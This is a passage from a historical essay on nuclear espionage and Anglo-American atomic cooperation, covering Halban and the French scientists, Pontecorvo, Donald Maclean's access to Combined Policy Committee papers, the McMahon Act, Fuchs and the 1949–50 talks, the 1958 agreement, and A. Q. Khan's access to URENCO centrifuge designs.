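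According to Groves's memoir, which Isegoria's *France acquired a bargaining power out of all proportion* (2025) quotes at length, Halban took France's entire stock of heavy water to England when the country fell in June 1940. Joliot-Curie had also orally commissioned him to get the best terms he could for French interests in atomic energy. The British had thus taken on a physicist who was also a negotiator for a French state body. The Nuclear Museum counts five prominent French scientists who contributed to the Manhattan Project, and several of them, like Halban, worked in Montreal.

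In July 1944 General Charles de Gaulle, head of the French provisional government, visited Ottawa. Goldschmidt later described how he, Guéron and the physicist Pierre Auger decided that de Gaulle had to know about the bomb. Guéron, who had joined de Gaulle's Free French during the war, spoke to him alone for a few minutes. He told de Gaulle that the Americans were building the weapon, and explained what it would mean for world politics and why France should resume its own research. He gave de Gaulle no designs, but the project's existence was itself one of the best-kept secrets of the war, and France was not a party to the Quebec Agreement.

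Groves thought Halban went further. Halban travelled to London in November 1944, and Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for Tube Alloys, let him go on to liberated Paris to see Joliot-Curie. He was to give only the "barest outline" of the work. Groves's agents questioned him when he returned to London, and Groves concluded that he had disclosed vital American research and confirmed things that Joliot-Curie could only have suspected. Halban maintained that he had revealed no nuclear secrets and had talked about patents. Groves disliked the French claims from the start, and his account alone does not establish what the two men discussed.

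Britain had helped to create the problem by making conflicting promises. Before the Quebec Agreement, it had agreed with the French scientists that, broadly, Britain would hold the rights to their patents outside French territory and France would receive the rights within it, including rights to later inventions by the team. That gave the French a reasonable expectation of hearing how the work was going. The Quebec Agreement's clause on third parties conflicted with that expectation, so Britain could hardly satisfy one partner without offending the other. American officials later complained that nobody had told them about the French commitment when Roosevelt signed.

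Groves saw no conflict. He said that Americans had developed the information with American money, and that Britain had received it only under the exchange agreements. His view hardened after Joliot-Curie met Anderson in February 1945 and warned him that France would have to turn to Russia if Britain and the United States went on excluding it. Isegoria also includes Groves's one consolation, a remark by Joliot-Curie that the British had told him a great deal and the Americans almost nothing.

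The Americans kept Halban from leaving North America for a year. Groves also insisted that Goldschmidt leave Canada, although Cockcroft wanted to keep him. But Groves had no such control over Auger, who had returned to France by the time the French government told Joliot-Curie in May 1945 to start a national atomic project. The British assured Groves that Auger would correct the French only if they made serious mistakes. Groves trusted Auger's integrity, but recognised that "his greatest loyalty was to his own country".

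Better vetting would not have prevented this, because Britain already knew who the French scientists were and where their loyalties lay, and employed them for what they knew. The secrets could have stayed inside the partnership if Britain had kept these scientists out of the laboratory, which would have lost it much of its expertise, or if the three governments had settled France's claim before the exchange began.

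### Was Pontecorvo a spy?

Bruno Pontecorvo worked with Fermi in Italy and with Joliot-Curie in Paris before he joined the Montreal Laboratory in 1943. He helped design NRX, the large research reactor at Chalk River, and moved to Harwell in 1949. In September 1950, seven months after Fuchs's arrest, he broke off a family holiday in Italy, travelled to Finland with his wife and three sons, and went on to the Soviet Union. He reappeared in public in 1955 and said he worked only on peaceful research.

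Pontecorvo defected and had communist sympathies, but nobody has proved that he spied in Canada. The evidence against him is indirect. Soviet military intelligence obtained uranium samples and blueprints of the NRX reactor that Nunn May could not have supplied, so someone else must have. Pontecorvo, who knew the reactor well, is the leading suspect, but several hundred people worked at the laboratory, and his flight made him easy to suspect.

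The royal commission did not mention Pontecorvo, but that does little to clear him. Gouzenko could expose only what passed through Zabotin's office. Taschereau and Kellock describe five cipher clerks at the embassy, each using a cipher that the others did not know, and one of them served the secret police. If Pontecorvo reported to that service, Gouzenko would have had no reason to see his name. Whether or not Pontecorvo spied before 1950, his move to the Soviet Union that year gave it a physicist who knew the Canadian reactor work.

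## What could Donald Maclean learn as a liaison official?

Donald Maclean was a diplomat who had studied modern languages at Cambridge and had no scientific training. In 1947 and 1948 he was the British member of the secretariat of the Combined Policy Committee, which oversaw the atomic partnership. While Fuchs and Nunn May knew parts of the technical work, Maclean's job let him follow how the three governments shared their uranium, what each wanted from the others and where they disagreed.

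### How he got the job

Maclean was the son of a British Cabinet minister and was openly communist as a student. Soviet intelligence recruited him in 1934 and told him to give up politics and join the diplomatic service. When the interview board asked about his views, he admitted that communism had once attracted him but said he was gradually losing faith in it, and the board believed him. Over two years in the late 1930s, he supplied enough documents to fill 45 boxes.

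Maclean went to the British embassy in Washington in the spring of 1944 as second secretary and rose to first secretary. The foreign secretary, Herbert Morrison, told the Commons that Maclean had dealt with the political side of atomic matters between January 1947 and August 1948 (Hansard, 1951). Maclean then moved to the embassy in Cairo.

Robert Cecil, a fellow diplomat, remembered Maclean as someone who would take over a complicated job from any colleague who was ill, on leave or less keen. Cecil later concluded that this was how Maclean got access to the papers Soviet intelligence most wanted. An embassy official could widen his access by helping colleagues, whereas Fuchs could not move to Los Alamos until American physicists asked for him.

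The Americans had less control over Maclean than over the scientists of the British Mission, because an embassy chooses its own diplomats. The committee did approve changes in its personnel, but in December 1947 it did so on the basis of a paper that the joint secretaries, including Maclean, had written. The Foreign Office also knew less about him than it should have. According to *The Missing Spies*, a 1955 Time article on the British government's white paper about the case, the searching inquiries into staff who handled highly secret information dated from 1952, the year after he fled.

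### What the committee's papers contained

Maclean and his Canadian counterpart, Thomas Stone, signed the Department of State's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947). Robert Lovett, the acting secretary of state, chaired the meeting on 10 December, the first in ten months. He wanted to discuss scientific information, uranium and a possible public announcement.

Lovett said frankly that Washington had brought the talks forward to keep atomic matters out of the congressional debate on the Marshall Plan. He saw little hope of progress in the United Nations talks on controlling atomic energy, where the Soviet Union and Poland opposed the majority, though the United States did not intend to break them off. He also wanted to set aside most of the wartime agreements, because the three governments could not agree on the basis of their atomic relations. A Soviet negotiator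 at the United Nations would have found all of this useful, and Maclean could understand it without knowing any physics.

The committee considered what to say if news of the meeting leaked. Lord Inverchapel, the British ambassador, described the cover stories that would explain why so many British atomic experts were in the United States.

Seven months later Maclean was again in the secretariat, according to the Department of State's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1948). On 7 July the committee approved a report on uranium allocations for the first quarter and accepted another on talks with South Africa about buying more. The members discussed how to strengthen the position of the Belgian prime minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, whose country controlled the uranium mines of the Congo. Donald Carpenter, representing the American defence establishment, regretted that cooperation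 on detecting distant nuclear explosions had not yet begun. The Soviet Union was then thirteen months from its first test, and a government preparing a secret test would have wanted to know about the delay, even if the United States could detect some explosions by itself.

In December 1947 the committee divided its detailed work between two small groups, one for scientific information and one for uranium, with different American members in each. Both groups reported back to the committee, so its secretaries could see what each had concluded. Compartmentalisation therefore limited what the specialists knew about each other's work much more than it limited what the officials who circulated the papers could learn.

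Maclean's view of the American position was still incomplete. The American members had met separately on 24 November to plan the negotiations. According to the Department of State's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947), one aim was to increase the supply of uranium ore to the United States. In the full committee, Lovett put this politely as disposing of surplus materials in the way that best served "our common security". He was blunter with Congress, saying in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948) that the stockpile in Britain had to be reduced and most of it moved out of the British Isles. Maclean could probably have worked this out from the British side, since British officials had to decide how to answer the demand.

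### How uranium figures reveal a bomb programme

Uranium was scarce in the 1940s, and a government that knew how much ore a rival received could estimate how many bombs that rival might build. The United States and Britain bought ore together through the Combined Development Trust, which Groves chaired. Groves (1945) estimated in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* that the Trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of the output of the countries then producing uranium. The Trust's purchases therefore covered much of what the Western programmes could hope to use.

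The total was not enough to estimate the number of American bombs, which also depended on how the partners divided the ore. In July 1945, while the war was still on, the committee gave the United States everything the Trust received, although this left Britain without a reserve, according to the Department of State's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*. After the war the partners had to negotiate each division. History Commons describes a British file on ore from the Congo that includes the weights of shipments, talks on future quotas, and complaints that the Americans were slow to send Britain its uranium. Maclean may not have handled that file, but it concerned the same allocations that went before his committee.

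A rough estimate of the number of bombs takes three figures:

bombs per year = tons of uranium used per year × plutonium obtained per ton ÷ plutonium per bomb

Spyscape's *Donald Maclean*, which draws on a biography by Roland Philipps, says Maclean told Moscow that Groves planned to use 600 tons of uranium a year. We can only roughly estimate how many bombs that would supply. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and we can reasonably assume that reactors of the time produced 200 to 300 grams of plutonium from each ton of uranium. Each bomb would then take 20 to 30 tons of uranium, so 600 tons would be enough for 20 to 30 bombs a year.

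That is an upper limit, because some of the ore would have been in storage or in transit, and a shortage of reactors could have limited production. The estimate also depends on the design of the bomb, since a better design needs less plutonium. Fuchs had already given Moscow the implosion design, so Maclean's figures would have been more useful to the Soviet Union than to a government that had only the tonnage.

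Factory output, where available, gives a more direct answer. The 400 grams of uranium-235 a day that Nunn May reported in 1945 would come to 146 kilograms in a year. That was enough for about two bombs of the Hiroshima type, each using about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. Ore figures are less exact but are a better guide to how far a programme can grow. After the war, British planners tried to assess the Soviet programme in the same way and admitted they did not know how far a lack of uranium might limit it.

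Moscow could also have learned from the papers that uranium supply was an American weakness. In December 1947 Lovett said that getting more uranium was of "real and urgent importance" to the United States. According to a later American letter in the Department of State files, Washington had reopened talks with its partners when its raw-material situation "became acute".

### The building pass and the declassification conference

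Time reported that Maclean had a pass that admitted him to the headquarters of the US Atomic Energy Commission at any hour. The magazine did not say who issued the pass or how he used it. It also called him head of chancery in Washington, a post that other accounts give him only in Cairo, so its details need some caution. An embassy secretary who regularly met the commission's officials could have had an ordinary reason for a pass. It would have been dangerous if he could use it at night, without an escort, in rooms where people had left papers out. But a pass to an office building would not have admitted him to a laboratory or a production plant.

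Fuchs's part in the November 1947 conference on releasing wartime atomic information is better documented than Maclean's. Fuchs landed in New York on 11 November, and the Atomic Energy Commission confirmed after his arrest that he had attended, according to Papers Past's *Official U.S. Discussions*. An American scientist who met him there later described him as shy and said he never talked about politics.

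Accounts of Maclean's career often place him at the conference too. The commission's statement does not help settle this, because it dates from February 1950, fifteen months before he fled, when the commission had no reason to mention him. In his answer to the Commons, Morrison referred to discussions between the three countries in general and did not name the conference.

Maclean could learn about the subject without attending. At the July 1948 meeting the committee considered a draft public statement that mentioned a "Declassification Guide". The Canadian ambassador, Hume Wrong, objected to the term because it might suggest that the governments had much more to release later. Such a guide is sensitive even though its purpose is to make information public. Officials have to agree on what to withhold before they can decide what to publish, and a rival can learn from a list of withheld subjects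 which ones they think matter.

### What reached Moscow

Maclean's access to the committee's papers is well documented, but there is much less evidence of what he did with them.

| Material | Evidence that he had it | Evidence that Moscow received it |
|---|---|---|
| Churchill's messages to Roosevelt, 1944 | He was serving at the Washington embassy | A Soviet cable that VENONA codebreakers read |
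| Plans to use 600 tons of uranium a year | No official paper connects him with the figure | Spyscape, drawing on Philipps |
| Committee papers, 1947–48 | His signature and place in the secretariat | An American appraisal that assumed he had passed them on |
| Attlee's talks with President Truman, December 1950 | He headed the Foreign Office's American Department | Later accounts that he gave a record to his Soviet controller, Yuri Modin |

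The intercepted cables are the strongest evidence that Maclean spied. The CIA's *Venona* counts more than 2,900 Soviet telegrams from 1940 to 1948 that Western specialists could read at least in part. Twelve contained material from an agent code-named Homer, whom investigators eventually identified as Maclean. One from August 1944 described Churchill's attempt to persuade Roosevelt to give up the planned landing in southern France and attack through northern Italy instead.

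But Soviet officers sent those twelve cables between June 1944 and April 1945, and Maclean's atomic duties began almost two years later. The cables show that he had passed on secrets of the highest level from the same embassy, so he likely did the same with the committee's papers, but they do not identify any committee paper that he handed over.

The lack of later cables does little to clear him. An agent who supplies whole documents on film does not need them sent by telegram, and Maclean had worked with photographs since the 1930s. According to a Soviet defector's account, which Time repeated, he developed his own microfilm in a pharmacy darkroom after he returned to England.

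### Two assessments of the damage

By 1949 the British knew that secrets had leaked from their Washington embassy, but they did not settle on Maclean until the spring of 1951. A newly deciphered cable mentioned that Homer was going to New York, where his pregnant wife was staying with her mother. This matched Maclean's movements in 1944.

The Americans shared this work with Kim Philby, who was by then Britain's liaison officer with the CIA and the FBI in Washington. Philby, also a Soviet agent, recognised Maclean as Homer and used the Americans' information to protect him. He and Guy Burgess, another British diplomat working for Moscow, arranged for Burgess to return to London and warn Maclean. On 25 May 1951 Maclean and Burgess took a night ferry to France and went on to the Soviet Union.

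According to Hansard, Morrison told the Commons a month later that Maclean "had no access to confidential technical information". But an official American appraisal concluded that all information about the three countries' atomic planning and Anglo-American policy in post-war Europe, up to the day he fled, had undoubtedly reached the Soviet Union.

The two statements could both be true, because Morrison was talking about technical secrets and the American appraisal was about plans. The surviving minutes give Morrison's claim some support, because the committee left the scientific exchange to a separate group of technically qualified people. But the committee also received a report from its scientific advisers in July 1948. The Department of State did not print that report with the minutes, so his claim is hard to check.

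Morrison's answer also left out the most important point about Maclean, which was that the uranium allocations and negotiating positions were secrets in their own right. A member of the Commons might have concluded that little harm had been done. Morrison added that Maclean's connection with atomic matters had ended in August 1948. That was true of his duties in Washington, but by the end of 1950 Maclean was running the American Department in London. That December, Attlee and Truman discussed whether the United States might use atomic bombs in Korea.

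The American appraisal probably overstated its certainty. Its conclusion was an inference from Maclean's access, not a record of what Moscow received. Officials who have to repair the damage are still wise to assume that a spy passed on everything he saw.

The 1955 white paper deliberately left out how the investigators had worked, so the public did not learn from it that intercepted cables had exposed Maclean. The VENONA releases of the 1990s showed this, and also how little of the intercepted evidence concerned atomic energy.

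Other evidence suggests that his atomic spying began much earlier. Spyscape quotes Philipps as writing that Moscow named Maclean as the source of a secret British report on uranium, which went to the War Cabinet in September 1941. If so, he was passing on atomic secrets at about the time Fuchs began, more than five years before he joined the committee's secretariat. Other historians have named John Cairncross, another Soviet agent from Cambridge, as the source of that report, so the earlier date is uncertain.

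The British files also need careful reading. Coldspur argues that senior MI5 officers kept some facts about the Soviet agents from the junior staff investigating them, and that some of the resulting memoranda were badly mistaken. If an MI5 paper plays down the damage, its writer may simply not have known all the facts.

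## Did the spy cases break Anglo-American nuclear cooperation?

The exposure of Fuchs and Maclean cannot have started the break in Anglo-American nuclear cooperation, though it may have prolonged it. In August 1946, Truman signed the McMahon Act, under which the United States withheld most of its atomic knowledge from Britain. British officials still trusted both men then, and Maclean did not flee until 1951. Nunn May's case could have contributed to the break, because it became public while Congress was still writing the law.

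| Date | Sharing between the governments | Spy cases and other events |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | | Gouzenko defects in Ottawa |
| November 1945 | Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King promise "full and effective cooperation" | |
| February 1946 | | The Canadian spy ring becomes public |
| April 1946 | Truman rejects the British reading of the promise | |
| August 1946 | The McMahon Act becomes law | |
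| January 1948 | The modus vivendi allows exchange in nine areas | |
| September 1949 | Talks on a joint programme begin | The United States detects the first Soviet test |
| February 1950 | The talks stop | British police arrest Fuchs |
| September 1950 | | Pontecorvo leaves for the Soviet Union |
| May 1951 | | Maclean flees |
| October 1952 | | Britain tests its first atomic bomb |
| October 1957 | Eisenhower and Macmillan agree to pool their efforts | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik |
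| July 1958 | The two countries sign the Mutual Defence Agreement | |

### A promise the two sides read differently

The British believed they had two promises of post-war cooperation. The first was the 1944 understanding between Roosevelt and Churchill. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* says that Roosevelt never disclosed it to any member of his government, so American officials could hardly feel bound by it. The second was a short memorandum that Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King signed in Washington on 16 November 1945. They promised full cooperation even though all three already knew about the Soviet network in Canada from Gouzenko's defection ten weeks earlier.

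The Combined Policy Committee then tried to turn the memorandum into an agreement and failed. Gordon Arneson records two American objections in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, which he wrote as the State Department's adviser on atomic energy. The United Nations Charter requires members to register their treaties, and publishing a private atomic pact could have upset the talks on international control. Britain had also announced that it would build large reactors to produce plutonium, and the American members doubted that they should help build them in a country so exposed to attack in a future war.

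Attlee took the dispute to Truman in a telegram that reached Washington on 16 April 1946, and Truman replied four days later, according to a list of documents in the State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*. In the exchange that followed, Attlee argued that Britain had given up building its own plants during the war and was now entitled to help. He complained that the Americans cooperated readily over uranium, which benefited them, but much less readily over information. Truman answered that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science. He said that nobody had told him it meant handing over plant designs, and that he had not signed with that understanding.

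Attlee also sought Canada's support. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (Acheson, 1946) reported that Attlee had urged Mackenzie King to take a strong line on what the phrase meant.

None of the reasons the Americans gave concerned spies. The Canadian scandal was public by April and may have hardened Truman's attitude without appearing in his telegrams. But he had known about the spy ring since the autumn, and Brown notes that Groves, the science adviser Vannevar Bush and Secretary of State James Byrnes had opposed the terms of the November agreement. The partnership was failing within months of Japan's surrender, mainly because the two governments had never agreed on what they were promising.

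### The McMahon Act

Senator Brien McMahon's original bill was fairly open. Its main purpose was to transfer the atomic programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and it offered the prospect of some scientific exchange with other countries. Hearings began in January 1946. After the news from Canada broke in February, Congress tightened the section on information and changed its title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". The Senate passed the bill on 1 June and the House on 20 July, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The final Act created a category of "restricted data", which covered civilian as well as military information, and anyone who passed it on could face the death penalty.

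This sequence is the best evidence that espionage caused the break. The Nuclear Museum concludes that Nunn May's actions led the United States to end the exchange. Brown writes, more cautiously, that the scandal came at a critical moment and helped people who already wanted to keep the "secret" in American hands. It also discredited the scientists who had been campaigning for international control, because Nunn May's defence of his conduct sounded much like their public arguments.

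Groves was among those who wanted tighter control, and he may have helped to make the scandal public. *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the Nuclear Secrecy blog, attributes the February news to a leak by Groves and says he was not especially worried about the ring itself, partly because it was only a Canadian ring. Historians have also suggested other sources for the story. If Groves did leak it, the scandal reached Congress partly because an opponent of sharing saw that it would be useful, which makes it hard to treat espionage and the wish for a monopoly as separate causes.

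Another explanation is that Congress did not know what commitments it was breaking. The Senate had not seen the Quebec Agreement when it voted on the McMahon Act. According to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that "there would have been no McMahon Act" if senators had seen the agreement.

McMahon may have been right that Congress would have hesitated to override a signed agreement with an ally. But he was speaking six years later to a prime minister with a grievance, and his record does not suggest he would have been generous. In June 1949, when he knew about the wartime agreements, he told a State Department official that he was inclined to persuade Britain to stop making bomb material.

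Other members of Congress were also displeased when the administration disclosed the agreements in 1947. They learned that the United States had promised not to use the bomb without British consent, and that Britain was receiving half the uranium from the Congo while American plants ran short. According to a later State Department account, ending the British right of consent was a main aim of the negotiations that followed. Secrecy about the Quebec Agreement probably made the Act harsher on Britain, but Congress did not want to share more once it knew of the agreement.

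### The modus vivendi

The Americans resumed negotiations because they needed uranium. Since July 1946 the two countries had split new ore equally, and Britain was receiving its share faster than it could use it. In January 1947 Britain had secretly decided to build its own bomb. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told the ministers who made the decision that "we could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly."

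The result was the modus vivendi, a working arrangement that the Combined Policy Committee recorded in its minutes on 7 January 1948. It replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended Britain's right of consent. The United States would receive all the Congo's ore for two years and could draw on the British stockpile if it needed more. In return, the two sides would exchange information in nine areas, including health and safety, the design of natural-uranium reactors, and the detection of distant nuclear explosions. Each exchange had to be legal under the McMahon Act.

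The British soon found the arrangement disappointing. At talks in September 1949, John Cockcroft, the head of Harwell, complained that some of the approved exchanges had never happened. The director of the Argonne laboratory near Chicago refused to discuss anything classified with British visitors until Washington clarified its policy. The Americans grew more wary of helping with plutonium production after Britain told the committee that it would make atomic weapons. According to Brown, Maclean delivered that message. His spying played no part in the American reaction, since nobody in Washington yet knew of it.

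### The talks of 1949–50

Truman decided in the spring of 1949 to seek a much closer partnership. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary. A Program for Tripartite Negotiations* (1949) urged quick action because the uranium arrangements were about to expire. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, follows the negotiations almost week by week.

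Congress was the first obstacle. On 14 July Truman invited its leaders to Blair House. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, warned that bomb production would slow within three months if the two countries went back to splitting Congo ore equally. Senator Arthur Vandenberg thought the plan amounted to bailing out the British yet again. He asked whether the United States could make all the weapons and set some aside for Britain. Lilienthal and others replied that the British already knew from their wartime work how to make a bomb, but they did not convince him. The following week, two members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy were considering resigning over the proposals.

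The Soviet test changed the mood in the Joint Committee. American aircraft detected the radioactive debris in early September, and when Dean Acheson, now secretary of state, returned to the committee in October, even some of his harshest critics were satisfied.

The negotiators disagreed mainly about how much Britain should build for itself. At first Britain wanted its own complete atomic programme and unrestricted access to American information. On 2 December Carroll Wilson, the Commission's general manager, offered a complete exchange of information, with British and Canadian scientists working in every part of the American programme. Under this offer, Britain would limit itself to two reactors, the plants to process their fuel and the research at Harwell, and would trade its plutonium for American bombs.

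Arneson (1949), in *The American Secretary of the Combined Policy Committee to the British Secretary*, set out Wilson's reasoning. A separate British weapons establishment would take most of the time of Britain's best people for several years, while their ideas could quickly improve a large stockpile if they worked in American laboratories. Arneson added that these were not formal proposals.

In its reply, which reached Acheson on 29 December, Britain accepted most of this. It would join its weapons work to the American programme and limit its production to two reactors and a small enrichment plant. It would keep a limited number of American bombs at home and store any others due to it in Canada. But it reserved the right to change its production plans and to continue some weapons work of its own, and it referred to integration over the next three years. Some American officials suspected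 that Britain meant to learn what it could in that time and then continue independently.

### Did Fuchs end the talks?

The talks were already stalled when the news about Fuchs reached the Commission on 2 February 1950. The commissioners had discussed the British reply on 5 January and disliked it. Lilienthal thought the negotiators had bargained too narrowly, while others objected that the British had not mentioned common war plans or worried about the three-year limit. Any agreement would probably also have needed approval from Congress.

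On the other hand, the two sides had moved much closer together. On 18 January two State Department officials who had taken part in the talks reported that Britain had come close to the American position on weapons research and other military questions. They saw two serious problems left: Britain's wish to build more production plants, which they thought was hardly a real dispute, and the sharing of industrial information. Hewlett and Duncan conclude that the news about Fuchs ended hopes for a tightly integrated programme, but that the chances of close cooperation were "problematical" even without him.

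Fuchs does seem to have been an excuse, but his arrest also made cooperation harder to defend. Wilson had offered to place British scientists throughout the American programme, and Fuchs, who had done his worst damage at Los Alamos, was the kind of expert Britain might have sent. The Americans could have restarted a stalled argument about reactors, but after the arrest they would have had to explain to Congress why they were inviting more scientists on Britain's assurance.

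Suspicion spread at once to other British staff. Lewis Strauss, a commissioner who had long resisted sharing, objected that British members of the joint uranium-buying agency had offices in the Commission's headquarters and passes that let them enter at will. The New Zealand newspaper the Press reported in *Alleged Leakage of Atomic Data* (1950) that Truman discussed the arrest with his Cabinet. For some politicians, the arrest confirmed what they already thought. Kassimeris and Price quote Senator John Bricker, who had always opposed using foreign scientists on atomic projects, as saying the arrest "makes me even more certain I am right".

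Officials had been calmer while the matter was secret. In November 1949 Wilson had told the Commission about an FBI letter on a British investigation into atomic espionage. Lilienthal and Strauss missed that meeting, but the other three commissioners attended, and a month later the Commission still gave its lukewarm approval to Wilson's offer. In 1945, too, the three leaders had promised full cooperation while keeping the Canadian spy ring secret. In both cases the political damage came when the public found out. But the commissioners also knew much less in November than in February, because the FBI letter did not identify a Los Alamos scientist who had confessed.

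Historians disagree about how much cooperation the arrest ended. Brown writes that Fuchs's confession ended the modus vivendi, but Arneson described it as still in force a few years later. He said exchange continued in the nine areas, though Britain still received less than it wanted. He blamed the McMahon Act for the limits and did not mention Fuchs. Arneson's account is the better evidence because he had taken part in the negotiations and was briefing his own colleagues.

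The Commission's behaviour supports him. After learning of the confession, it approved an exchange with Britain that same morning on purifying zirconium, a metal used in reactors. *What's the Context?* likewise says that the talks stopped but the fundamentals of atomic cooperation did not change. Fuchs's arrest ended the attempt to build a joint programme, but the limited exchange continued.

### Vetting to satisfy Washington

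Britain began tightening its security before Fuchs confessed. In July 1946, two months after Nunn May's conviction, MI5's deputy head, Guy Liddell, wrote in his diary that the service would need informants in every laboratory doing atomic work. By May 1948 Harwell had dismissed three junior researchers for their communist connections.

British officials usually checked a person by comparing their name with the records MI5 already held. Someone with nothing damaging on record would pass, even if nobody had ever looked into their life. In positive vetting, officials investigate the person's background and politics and question people who know them. In security talks with Britain and Canada after the arrest, American officials pressed for stricter checks. Kassimeris and Price write that Attlee's government introduced positive vetting for atomic work because it realised it had to prove to the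 Americans that Britain was serious about security.

Events kept undermining that effort. Pontecorvo left Harwell for the Soviet Union in September 1950, and according to Brown the British government designed its inquiry into the case to avoid further damage to the nuclear negotiations. Such an inquiry was unlikely to reassure anyone who suspected the British of hiding their failures. American anger grew when Maclean fled in May 1951. American officials also took Nunn May's early release from prison as a sign that Britain was soft on communism.

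Acheson later wrote that the talks had gone into "a deep freezer from which they did not emerge in my time". He left office in January 1953.

### What the partners lost

An assessment of what Fuchs gave Moscow does not cover the help that Washington and London later declined to give each other. Britain developed bombs and built plants that duplicated earlier American work. The Americans did without the British scientists whose ideas Wilson had wanted for the main stockpile. British ministers also knew little about American plans for an air war, although American bombers had been stationed in Britain since 1948. Brown writes that this lack of information severely limited Britain's ability to plan its own defence.

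Most of these losses cannot be attributed to the spies, because the McMahon Act and American reluctance would have caused many of them anyway. The clearest loss due to Fuchs is the chance of a joint programme in 1950. If the talks had a one-in-three chance of succeeding, the expected loss to the partners from his exposure was a third of the programme's value to them. Nobody can firmly estimate that chance or the programme's value, but the expected loss could be large even if the talks would probably have failed.

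After Fuchs, even a British scientist with a spotless record had less chance of working on American weapons. In a partnership of several states, a state that vetted its own staff carefully could still lose access because another partner's check had failed.

### Why cooperation returned in 1958

Britain's first test, in October 1952, did not restore American cooperation. Churchill had expected to shame Truman into sharing when he visited Washington in January 1952, but he came away with nothing tangible. In November the United States tested a thermonuclear device far beyond anything Britain had. President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, thought the McMahon Act treated allies unreasonably. Strauss, now his adviser on atomic energy and later the Commission's chairman, was less willing to share.

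Relations were improving slowly by 1956, when the US Air Force agreed to share some of its targeting plans with the Royal Air Force. They then collapsed over Suez, when the United States refused to support the British and French attack on Egypt. That breach involved no spies and was over within a few months.

The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that Soviet missile technology had moved ahead and gave Eisenhower an urgent reason to act. The new prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to him at once to propose that the two countries pool their efforts. They met in Washington later that month, and Eisenhower promised to seek a change in the law. Congress amended it the following summer to allow sharing weapon designs with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own nuclear weapons, which in practice meant Britain. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on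 3 July 1958.

By then, the secrets Fuchs had passed on gave the United States little reason to exclude Britain. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear device in 1953, so withholding the same knowledge from Britain no longer kept it secret from the Soviets. Eisenhower applied this reasoning when he told Macmillan that about four applications were too secret to pool unless the Soviet Union already knew about them, and that he thought it knew about two.

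Britain also had more to offer after exploding its own thermonuclear devices in 1957, so the Americans had more to gain from an exchange and less to lose. When weapon designers from the two countries met in 1958, the British account of their work surprised the American delegates so much that they called a recess. Positive vetting may have made it easier for Congress to agree, but the law it passed allowed weapon designs to be shared only with countries that had made progress in developing weapons, which Britain had done largely without American help.

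## How did A. Q. Khan take centrifuge designs from a URENCO subcontractor?

In March 1970, twelve years after signing the Mutual Defence Agreement with the United States, Britain signed the Treaty of Almelo with the Netherlands and West Germany. The three countries combined their work on the gas centrifuge in the URENCO consortium. They wanted to sell reactor fuel, not build weapons, and had no wartime deadline to excuse careless vetting. Within six years A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor, had left for Pakistan with much of what he had learned about the centrifuges.

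A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins uranium gas at very high speed. The heavier isotope moves towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each machine enriches the gas so little, engineers connect thousands of them in a cascade. The machines that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if the operator keeps feeding the gas through them.

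### Who was responsible for Khan?

The British, Dutch and German governments supervised URENCO's security rules through a joint committee. Each country had an industrial partner in the consortium. The Dutch partner, Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), ran the enrichment plant at Almelo and gave research contracts to the Physical Dynamics Research Laboratory (FDO) in Amsterdam, part of the engineering group VMF-Stork. Khan worked for FDO, which was separated from the British and German governments by both UCN and URENCO.

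Khan was an ordinary contractor's employee from the Dutch point of view, but the British and Germans had to treat him as partner personnel because the Dutch had admitted him. He was also a citizen of Pakistan, which was not part of the consortium.

Two Dutch ministries shared responsibility for the project's security. The Ministry of Economic Affairs decided how sensitive each post was, and the BVD, the Interior Ministry's security service, vetted staff to match that rating. The interior minister explained this division to a parliamentary committee in October 1979, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van de vaste Commissie voor de Inlichtingen en Veiligheidsdiensten* (1979), a report to the lower house. In practice, the two firms decided which papers Khan read and which rooms he entered.

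### From a minor post to the design papers

Khan was born in Bhopal in 1936, moved to Pakistan in 1952 and studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven. When FDO hired him in 1972, Economic Affairs rated the post as low sensitivity, so the BVD made only a simple administrative check. The interior minister told the Tweede Kamer in January 2006 that the BVD had also asked the Belgian security service about Khan and learned nothing against him.

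Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, dates Khan's offer of help to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, so a more thorough check in 1972 would probably have found a well-qualified metallurgist with no connection to a weapons programme. Fuchs, by contrast, had an adverse record before he had access to secrets.

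Khan's job was to strengthen the metal parts of the centrifuges, so FDO had a practical reason to let him see them. He started in May 1972 and visited Almelo within a week, on 8 May. He had no official clearance for the plant, but Laufer writes that he returned many times with his employers' consent.

Khan's best opportunity came late in 1974, when UCN needed German design papers translated into Dutch. Khan, who had studied in Germany and the Netherlands, got the job. By the time he did the translation, he had already written to Bhutto. He had unsupervised access for 16 days to papers on two German centrifuges, the G-1 and the more advanced G-2. The interior minister told the 1979 committee that this access lasted two weeks, but said in the same meeting that Khan's post had not brought him into contact with vital information. That may have been true of the post as Economic Affairs had rated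 it in 1972.

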